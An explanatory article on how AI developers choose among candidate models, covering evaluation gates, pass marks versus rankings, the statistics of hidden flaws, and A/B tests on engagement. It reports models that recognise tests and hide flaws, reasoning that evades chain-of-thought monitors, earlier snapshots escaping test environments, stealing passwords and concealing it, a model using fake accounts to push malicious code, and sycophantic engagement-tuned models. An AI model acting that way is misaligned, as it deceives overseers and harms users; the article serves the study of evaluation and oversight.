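# How AI developers choose which of their models to release, replace and retire

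## How a developer comes to choose among its own models

An AI developer such as OpenAI, Google or Meta usually trains many versions of a language model for each one it releases. A trained version that the developer is considering for release is a *candidate model*, or candidate. The developer compares candidates using tests, staff judgement and often users' reactions, then releases one and drops the others. The measure or set of measures it uses to choose is the *selection criterion*.

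Candidate models from the same project can do about equally well at mathematics or coding but treat users quite differently, for instance in how readily they refuse or flatter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had done well on most of the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their worst impulses.

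### Why one project yields many candidates

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. This stage uses tens to hundreds of thousands of processors and trillions of units of text, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots. It produces a base model, which is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model continues any text it is given. *Post-training* is further training that turns the base model into a usable assistant.

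OpenAI describes its post-training as two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer, among other things. According to OpenAI, the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves and are hard to get right.

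Two candidates can differ in any of these ingredients. A team can train the same base model again with different example responses, an added reward signal, double the influence of an existing one, or an earlier stopping point, and each change produces a different set of weights. Hardly anyone would repeat pre-training to test such a change, because post-training is far cheaper. Progress also increasingly comes from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report's findings, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

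Teams also create candidates by training several specialists from one model and merging them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one team did this to build a model for in-house corporate use. The team trained three specialists from a single checkpoint (a saved state of the weights): one for following instructions strictly, one for calling software functions and one for general questions. Training for all three goals at once had made the model worse at following instructions strictly, because it gained more from the other rewards. The team then blended the specialists' weights, searching over a grid of possible proportions, each of which produced another candidate. A final "polish" stage produced more candidates. These matched the unpolished blend on general tests but did slightly worse on instructions and function calls, and the team dropped the stage.

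*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) takes the division of labour further. It describes a method for training specialist models on different hardware and timelines, then joining them into one model with a router, a small added component that directs work among them.

At OpenAI, the parts to combine are often small changes to the training process. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each, it often tested many minor adjustments separately and then combined them in one update. Ten optional adjustments allow 1,024 combinations, more than any developer is going to test. The developer tests each adjustment alone and then the bundle, so it relies heavily on the bundle test to catch problems that the adjustments cause together. OpenAI's early diagnosis of the April 2025 update was that several changes that had looked beneficial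 individually may have done the damage in combination.

### From many candidates to one release

Developers narrow the field of candidate models with increasingly expensive tests. They start with *internal evaluations*, which they run before users see a candidate: benchmarks with known answers, safety tests, and hands-on review by staff. These are cheap enough to run many of them on intermediate checkpoints as well as finished candidates, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta. Some only help rank the candidates, while others can stop a release. In early 2025, certain safety tests could block a launch at OpenAI, but the company used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress.

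The developer tests the remaining candidates on a small share of users in an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different models and compares how they respond. Usually one group keeps the current model and another gets the candidate. Only a few candidates can be tested at once. Meta's team typically gave each group 10% of the traffic for a week, which allowed at most ten groups, including the one that kept the old model.

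Developers can also test models outside the company on a *preference leaderboard*, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers. The best known is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models produced them. A developer can enter a candidate there under a code name and see how it performs before deciding whether to release it.

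The developer then releases one model, often in steps, and monitors complaints, ratings and changes in use. The model stays in service until the developer replaces it with a successor or has to withdraw it because of a fault. Since old versions can be stored, the developer can also restore the previous one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Companies' own accounts are the main source for this sequence, and they leave gaps. OpenAI lists its types of test in some detail but does not say how many candidates it drops, so outsiders cannot tell how many other models a new release was chosen over.

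### Training and selection

Training changes a model's weights, whereas in selection the developer keeps one of several finished models and drops the rest, without changing their weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism. It compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce.

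A test gives a developer different information depending on whether the developer trains on it or selects with it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains this with two people each looking for a French speaker. One asks people to translate a phrase until somebody can, and that person does speak French. The other, Bob, puts up a poster that names the phrase and offers £1,000,000 to the first person who can say it in French. The first passer-by looks it up with ChatGPT and takes the money, so Bob learns nothing about who speaks French.

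Training on a test works like the poster, since it changes the model in whatever way makes its answers pass. If the developer holds the test back until training is over, a pass is still evidence that the model has the goals its developer intended. How likely a passing model is to have those goals also depends on how common they are among the candidates. Suppose that only 1% of candidates have them, and that these are twice as likely to pass as the others. A pass then raises the chance that a candidate has the intended goals from 1% to just under 2%. The post acknowledges that selection helps little in such a case. If half the candidates had the intended goals, the same test would raise the chance from 50% to 67%.

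A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the line is less clear than this, because ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate to some degree with good behaviour. A developer therefore has to decide which measures to train on and which to hold in reserve. Meta's team built *reward models*, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. It used one kind to score answers during reinforcement learning, then compared finished candidates using both that kind and another that had played no part in the reinforcement learning. Using two kinds is better than using one, but both learned from the same collections of human preferences, so a bias in those preferences would probably show up in both.

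### When selection has lasting effects

A developer's choice among candidate models always affects the people who use the chosen model. It also shapes later models, but only if three conditions hold. The candidates must differ (*variation*), the developer must choose which to keep by some standard (*criterion*), and the next round of candidates must resemble the chosen model more than the rejected ones (*inheritance*).

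These are adapted from the conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970 and revised in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes both versions. Lewontin's conditions are that individuals differ, some types survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring resemble their parents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems easily meet all the conditions.

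One way to check the inheritance condition is to imagine that a different candidate had won. If the next round would have come out the same, the selection changed only one release. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, adds that the most successful parents in particular must have offspring with the trait. Suppose a candidate wins its A/B test because of a warm tone that arose by accident in one training run. If the developer goes back to the base model for the next version and the accident does not recur, the new version will lack the tone, however much users liked it.

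A new model inherits most directly from a released one when the developer copies the released model's weights and trains them further. The copy starts with everything the released model learned, including habits that nobody measured. The developer can also reuse the data, reward signals and settings that produced the released model. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

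Users' conversations with the released model also become material for its successor. A candidate that never reaches users produces no such conversations. In the cycle that Nie and colleagues describe, fine-tuning started from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 model, apparently in every round, so the previous winner's weights seem to have mattered less than the new conversations and the reward models built with them.

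OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that passed unintentionally from model to model. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers without them.

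During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting as in answers with it. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the example responses for GPT-5.5, a later model whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which a model's own outputs become training examples. It reports no experiment that separates this loop from other possible causes, so it is uncertain how much the loop contributed. Still, the case is decent evidence that a habit can survive several releases while no selection criterion measures it.

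### Where the likeness to evolution fails

A developer's choice among its own models is more like breeding than evolution in the wild. Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the breeding of dogs, pigeons and cattle. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), describes AI development as domestication, in which people set the criteria with foresight. He and Simon Friederich argue that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents.

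Even the comparison with a breeder is imperfect, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas a developer designs its variants. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that AI systems can also inherit what an earlier system acquired while in use. A developer can combine three specialist models into one candidate, or target a single unwanted trait, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward signal that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

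A developer can also change its criteria within weeks. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI announced that problems with personality and reliability would now be grounds to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. Researchers disagree about how free developers are to set these criteria. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favour whatever spreads best and so reduce safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems as long as people do the choosing.

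Control over the criterion does little good if the criterion is wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study a mathematical population whose members choose between two actions. The best policy is to take the first action with a frequency f equal to the probability p that it succeeds. Any other frequency costs the population growth, and the loss per generation is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

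When members can generate n variants of themselves and keep the best, a larger n always speeds up adaptation. In the most favourable case the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles it. But if the evaluator's target frequency is wrong, more variants only bring the population to that wrong frequency sooner. For example, if p is 0.7, the population starts at 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.9, the loss is about 0.02 at the start and about 0.15, seven times as large, at the target. The evaluator's scores improve all the way there. The model is simple and is not based on data from any actual company, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on the model's particular details.

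A sensible criterion can also fail if its tests miss what matters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding under human control can still go wrong because evaluators can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour. A catastrophic but very rare failure may never occur while they watch.

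## Internal evaluations and expert testing

In May 2025 OpenAI described fairly clearly which of its internal evaluations could stop a release and which only informed the people who decided.

### OpenAI's checks in early 2025

OpenAI tested each candidate on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, that covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to each candidate, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Their job is to design model behaviour, and they know the Model Spec, the company's written rules of behaviour, very well. OpenAI acknowledges that the work also takes judgement and taste.

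Separate safety tests focused on the harm a malicious user could do with the model's help. For its most capable models and for new kinds of product, the company also used *red teams*, people inside and outside the company who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Check | What it looked for | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability in mathematics, coding and chat; personality | Informed it |
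| Hands-on review by staff | Answers that feel unhelpful, disrespectful or contrary to the Model Spec | Informed it |
| Misuse tests | Direct harm by a malicious user | Could block a launch |
| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Could block a launch |
| Red teaming | Weakness against known harms, and new risks | Carried weight in the final decision |
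| Tests for deception and invented facts | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |

OpenAI's launch tests could block a candidate model for helping criminals, but none checked for sycophancy, such as flattering users. Some expert testers felt that the April 2025 candidate was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Under rules it announced afterwards, a bad impression from hands-on testing can block a launch. This rule is hard to follow, since someone has to hold back a model with good scores because colleagues dislike how it talks.

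### Release decisions in 2026

Developers report many of their test results in a *system card*, a document published alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers, among other areas, the model's skill at cyberattacks, how it handles harmful requests and how it behaves when using software tools on its own.

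Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of them in Mythos for organisations it has vetted. It was more cautious at first, and in April 2026 gave the first Mythos model only to selected partners, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The general version followed in June and passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. A developer can therefore release a model with dangerous skills to the public if it believes its safeguards will work.

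Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for such skills. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

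Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though some of its other results were worse than those of earlier models. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. On an overall measure of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developer does not intend, it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but this did not block the launch either. The safety instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

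A formal threshold can still leave room for judgement. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model's score fell in the range associated with the company's second level of concern about manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, explaining that the test no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones and that its targets were simulated people.

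The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this latitude is too great. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes". He cites an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5, though no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2, but asks what number would have met it. He disagrees outright with Anthropic's decision on a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The testing organisation METR had just estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times as fast.

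Some judgement is reasonable here, because a fixed threshold is a poor rule when the test is no longer informative. But a company that decides what a score means after seeing it can explain away an inconvenient one, and with a product waiting for release, it has a reason to. Setting the threshold in advance, and stating how the test will be replaced when it stops being informative, would answer most of Mowshowitz's complaint.

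Outside testers are a partial check on this freedom. Anthropic runs most evaluations itself but says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. METR's tests supported Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the level of the company's human researchers. However, outside testing is not always a condition of release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

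Developers also test checkpoints from different points in training, which Anthropic calls *snapshots*. The results show whether a fault is growing or shrinking while there is still time to correct it. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions broke out of closed test environments, collected passwords, removed data without permission and deliberately hid what they had done. The final version did such things far less often. System cards mostly report final scores, which don't show how earlier versions behaved. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the results come from the final snapshot unless Anthropic specifies otherwise.

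### Pass marks and rankings

A developer can use the same test as a *pass mark* or as a *ranking*. With a pass mark, the developer drops every candidate below a set score and treats the rest as equal on that test. With a ranking, the developer prefers the highest-scoring candidate. OpenAI used its misuse tests as pass marks. Developers usually use coding benchmarks as rankings, since more skill is better.

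Using a test as a pass mark and using it to rank candidates can select very different models. Suppose a developer has ten candidates. Nine score between 80 and 90 on an honesty test, and the tenth scores 99 because it has learned to recognise the questions, though it is no more honest than the others. If the developer sets a pass mark of 80 and then chooses among the ten on unrelated grounds, the tenth has a one in ten chance of release, whereas it is certain to be chosen if the developer picks the highest scorer. Adding candidates makes ranking less reliable, because a larger field is more likely to include a model that has found a way to score well without being more honest.

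A ranking also produces a winner even when every candidate is bad, whereas a pass mark can reject them all. That makes pass marks better suited to harms that should rule out a model however capable it is. But a pass mark does not distinguish a candidate that barely passes from one that passes easily, and a developer that sets pass marks on several measures may find that no candidate meets them all.

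In practice the two uses overlap. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* acknowledges that developers normally push a test score as high as they can, and use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. This can produce models that score well without having the quality the test is meant to measure, though the post describes this as much less of a problem than training on the test directly.

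### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of candidate models have a hidden flaw, and that a test catches 80% of the flawed ones but wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are flawed, and the test misses 40 of them. It passes 760 of the 800 sound ones. So 800 candidates pass, of which 40, or 5%, are flawed.

Now suppose the developer trains one candidate at a time and discards each failure until one passes. It might seem that enough attempts would eventually let a flawed model slip through, but the figure stays at 5%. Each attempt has a 4% chance of producing a flawed model that passes and a 20% chance of failing, which puts the developer back where it started. The total chance of releasing a flawed model is

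0.04 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2² × 0.04 + … = 0.04 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.05.

If four in five candidates pass a test, the developer needs an average of only 1.25 candidates to get one that passes. It would need an average of ten if nine in ten failed, which could be ruinously expensive if each candidate required a full training run.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, and several people on the Alignment Forum doubt that they are. Candidates from one project share most of their data and methods, and the same people thought them up. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that every candidate has the flaw and an 80% chance that none does, while the test's errors remain independent. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is flawed is still 5%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is flawed is 46%. After two failures and a pass, it is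 93%, but a developer that ignored the earlier failures would still estimate 5%.

Real projects presumably fall between these extremes, so failures should count against the remaining candidates. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* goes further and argues that a developer with a good test should use failures to learn which training methods to abandon, rather than simply producing new candidates until one passes.

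Training against the test can make a model pass either by removing the flaw or by teaching the model to hide it. If all 200 flawed candidates learn to hide it, they pass along with the 760 sound ones, and about 21% of the models that pass are flawed. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* predicts roughly this result when a small change to the weights can make a flawed model pass without removing the flaw.

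But training can also make the flaw rarer. Suppose every candidate passes after training, so that the test has become useless, but only 3% still have the flaw. The developer then releases a flawed model 3% of the time, which is better than the 5% it achieved by redrawing. In this example, training on the test comes out ahead if it cures more than three quarters of the flawed candidates. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes this argument in general form using Bayes' rule:

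odds of being sound after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that a sound model passes / chance that a flawed model passes).

Redrawing changes neither the odds before the test nor the ratio. Training on the test may raise those odds and lower the ratio, so the developer has to consider the product of the two, which is the odds after the test. In the example, the odds before the test are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so the odds after it are 19 to 1.

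The reply also suggests that a test can be more trustworthy early in training, when a model is less able to game it, which is a reason to test snapshots as well as the finished candidate. Some tests are worse than no test. If a developer favours models that confess few mistakes, a mostly honest model with small faults may do worse than a dishonest one that never confesses. Suppose 20% of candidates are flawed, and such a test passes 90% of flawed models but only half of sound ones. Then 31% of the models that pass are flawed, so the developer would have done better to release the first candidate it trained.

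Both arguments are theoretical, and the reply is right that neither policy is always better. Still, the developer can check whether a flaw has become rarer only if it keeps another test out of training. For a serious flaw, holding back at least one good test seems wise. The reserved test also needs to fail in different ways from the one used in training, or a model that learns to beat one may beat both. Two independent tests as good as the one in the example would cut the share of flawed models among those that pass both from 5% to about 1%, but would also reject nearly 10% of sound candidates. A second test that misses exactly the same flawed models as the first would not reduce that share at all.

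All of these calculations need a figure that developers seldom know, the share of flawed models that a test catches, called its *sensitivity*. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If we assume for simplicity that the test never fails a sound model, about one in 50 of the models that pass is flawed at 60% sensitivity, compared with about one in 3,200 at 99%. The post suggests measuring sensitivity with *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. This helps only to the extent that planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident.

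### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that a flawed model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*.

If half of the 200 flawed candidates recognise the test and hide their flaw, the test still catches 80 of the other 100. The remaining 120 flawed candidates pass along with the 760 sound ones, so the share of flawed models among those that pass rises from 5% to about 14%. Selection also makes the problem harder to find next time, because 100 of the 120 flawed models that pass can recognise the test.

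Recent models often notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's audit, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test conversation, and a judge model scores the findings. In 43% of conversations, the judge linked a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 to its awareness of being tested. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

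In its own test before the model's release, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This is higher than Anthropic's figure, but the two do not conflict. AISI counted every run in which the model considered the possibility, whereas Anthropic counted only conversations in which awareness appeared to affect the model's behavior. The test situations also differed.

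Neither number measures how much better or worse the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. cheema's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this, not even of the direction. A model that suspects a test but behaves the same anyway is no problem for the evaluator, and Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its written principles. The useful figure for choosing between candidates would be how much bad behaviour changes when evaluators make a test more or less realistic, or suppress the model's awareness of it.

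To find out whether a model can tell it is being tested, evaluators have often read the reasoning it writes before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. This method is becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

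An incident in July 2026 shows that a model's beliefs about testing can also make it behave worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested. A developer choosing between an old model and a new one would want to know which explanation is correct.

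In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed nobody was real. On this advice, a pass counts for much less than a failure when the model knew it was being tested.

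## Live tests on users and engagement metrics

A model's ability to recognise tests matters less in a live test, because the conversations are real. In an A/B test, the candidate model answers ordinary users, and the developer measures how often they come back, how much they write and how they rate the answers. These metrics don't measure whether an answer was true or helped the user.

### How an A/B test runs

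To assign users to groups at random, software usually converts each account number into an effectively random number, called a *hash*, which determines the account's group. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes this method at the Chinese social network RedNote, which gave each group 10% of the traffic to its AI search. An account always lands in the same group, so nobody switches models mid-conversation. Because the assignment is effectively random, the groups should be alike in age, language and habits. A large difference in behaviour between them must then come from the model, or from something that came with it, such as slower answers.

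The two models compared in a live test have to run at the same time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters. The paper reports only improvements over a baseline group in the same test, because the app and its users changed over the year.

Developers get results sooner when they test a candidate model on a larger share of traffic, but a bad model then reaches more people. Baidu used 1% of its search traffic to compare an AI search system with its old one, according to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025).

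A week-long test, like those of Meta's character-chatbot team, covers both working days and a weekend. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared three-day and seven-day results for 286 pairings of a candidate with a control on an AI assistant at Meta. The verdict (better, worse or undecided) was the same in 87.8% of cases, and none changed from better to worse or from worse to better. A week is therefore probably long enough to measure short-term reactions, but not the effects of months of use.

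The result of a test is an estimate with a margin of error. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give a worked calculation from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users there can put a heart on an answer, and about 0.1% of answers get one. Out of a million prompts, the baseline model would collect about 1,000 hearts. One candidate collected about 1,097, a lift of 9.7%. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with N prompts in each group, is

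√( p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N ),

which here comes to about 46 hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 7 extra hearts to 187. So the true lift could be less than 1% or nearly 19%, but because the interval excludes zero, the gain counts as statistically significant.

The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the experiment randomised users rather than prompts, and some users surely give hearts more often than others. If this raised the variance by even a fifth, the interval would include zero. Detecting a lift a tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many prompts.

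A simple launch rule is to release the candidate if the whole interval for the main metric lies above zero and no *guardrail metric*, a measure that the candidate must not worsen, has fallen. Developers rarely publish their exact rules. Many tests end without a clear answer. In the latest eight experiments that Li and colleagues analyse, 45 of 113 comparisons were still undecided after a week, and all 45 were among the 78 comparisons between models of the same capability tier. A developer choosing among several checkpoints is usually making this kind of comparison.

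### What ratings, returns and conversation length measure

A *satisfaction metric* measures how much people say they like a model's answers, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, hearts, or choices between two answers. An *engagement metric* measures how much people use the model.

Thumbs and hearts are easy to interpret and have some connection with later use. Han and colleagues compared the ratings new Meta AI users gave on their first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This is only a correlation, and cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to stay.

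Who gives ratings, and when, can bias them. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's character chatbots often didn't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.

An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how badly such a metric can mislead. They trained three candidates that differed only in the weight given to a reward model that predicts hearts, which was zero, moderate or three times the moderate weight. In the A/B test, the moderate candidate received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the heavily weighted one received 28% more. But they scored 4% and 16% lower on the team's own helpfulness measure, and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the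 baseline.

The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's answers, 2.0% of the moderate candidate's and 2.8% of the most heavily weighted candidate's. Some users of this last model got a goodbye at every turn, although they had given no sign of leaving. A developer choosing by hearts alone would have released it. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate candidate. They say that their method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

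In a side-by-side choice, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. This avoids the problem that some raters score more generously than others, but it measures only a noisy reaction to one answer at one moment. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge the same pairs of answers. Training a reward model on their choices barely improved its accuracy in predicting the choice of one annotator picked at random, which stayed around 59–60%. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

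The return rate, or *retention*, is the share of users who come back after a given time. It is closer to what a company wants, but it is slow to measure because users have to stay with the same model for the whole period. It also doesn't measure why users return. Li and colleagues point out that someone may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. They write that "engagement is not user welfare" and advise against using their engagement predictor as a launch criterion.

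Conversation length is available within hours, which makes it an attractive substitute for retention. Irvine and colleagues tested whether the two are correlated. Chai's chatbot wrote several possible replies, and a small reward model chose which one to send. The team trained three reward models, each on a different target, and compared chatbots using them with a chatbot that had no reward model over 30 days.

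| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer choosing by conversation length would have picked the system with the smallest gain in retention, although each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Length also depends on things other than the quality of the answers, such as speed, so a candidate can win just by being faster. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

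Whether a rise or a fall in a metric counts as an improvement depends on the product. In search, RedNote's team took fewer rewritten queries as a sign that one answer had been enough. Baidu counted both a 1.45% fall in changed queries and a 0.52% rise in the time people spent on the service as successes. But a chatbot company that measures conversation length would count fewer follow-up messages as a failure.

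Less capable models can also score higher on engagement. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a Chai chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. In a 30-day test with at least 10,000 users per group, this blend had higher engagement and retention than GPT-3.5, a model many times larger. Lu and colleagues conclude that users also found the blend more useful, but the test measured only whether people came back and how much time they spent.

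### Meta's character chatbots

CharacterFlywheel, the most detailed public account of selecting models by engagement, describes Meta's project to improve the models behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions, testing the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and releasing the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Its stated goal was engagement, which it divided into breadth and depth.

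*Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which users were active. If Y is 1 on a day when a user engages and 0 otherwise, then for n users over D days

breadth = (sum of Y over all users and days) / (n × D).

*Engagement depth* is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used the product at all:

depth = (total use by everyone) / (number of users with any use).

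The lift on either metric is 100 × (candidate's value / current model's value − 1).

Suppose each group has four users and the test lasts seven days. With the current model, one user sends 40 messages over seven active days, another sends 14 over three, a third sends 6 in one day, and the fourth never appears. Breadth is 11 active days out of a possible 28, or 39%, and depth is 60 messages divided by three active users, or 20. With the candidate, one user sends 44 messages over seven active days, another sends 16 over four, and the other two never appear. Breadth is still 39%, but depth is 60 divided by two, or 30, which is 50% higher. The total number of messages is the same, and depth rose only because one light user stayed away, so a developer has to read the two metrics together.

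Nie and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from user-level averages, which avoids the independence problem in the example of the hearts. Since a lift is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, they use a method called Fieller's theorem. A ratio r is plausible if

(T − rC)² / (s_T² + r²s_C²) ≤ 1.96²,

where T and C are the averages for the candidate and the current model, and s_T and s_C are their standard errors. If the current model averages 20 messages and the candidate 22, each with a standard error of 0.4, the lift is 10% and the interval runs from 4.3% to 16.0%. It extends slightly further upwards than downwards because of the uncertainty in the denominator.

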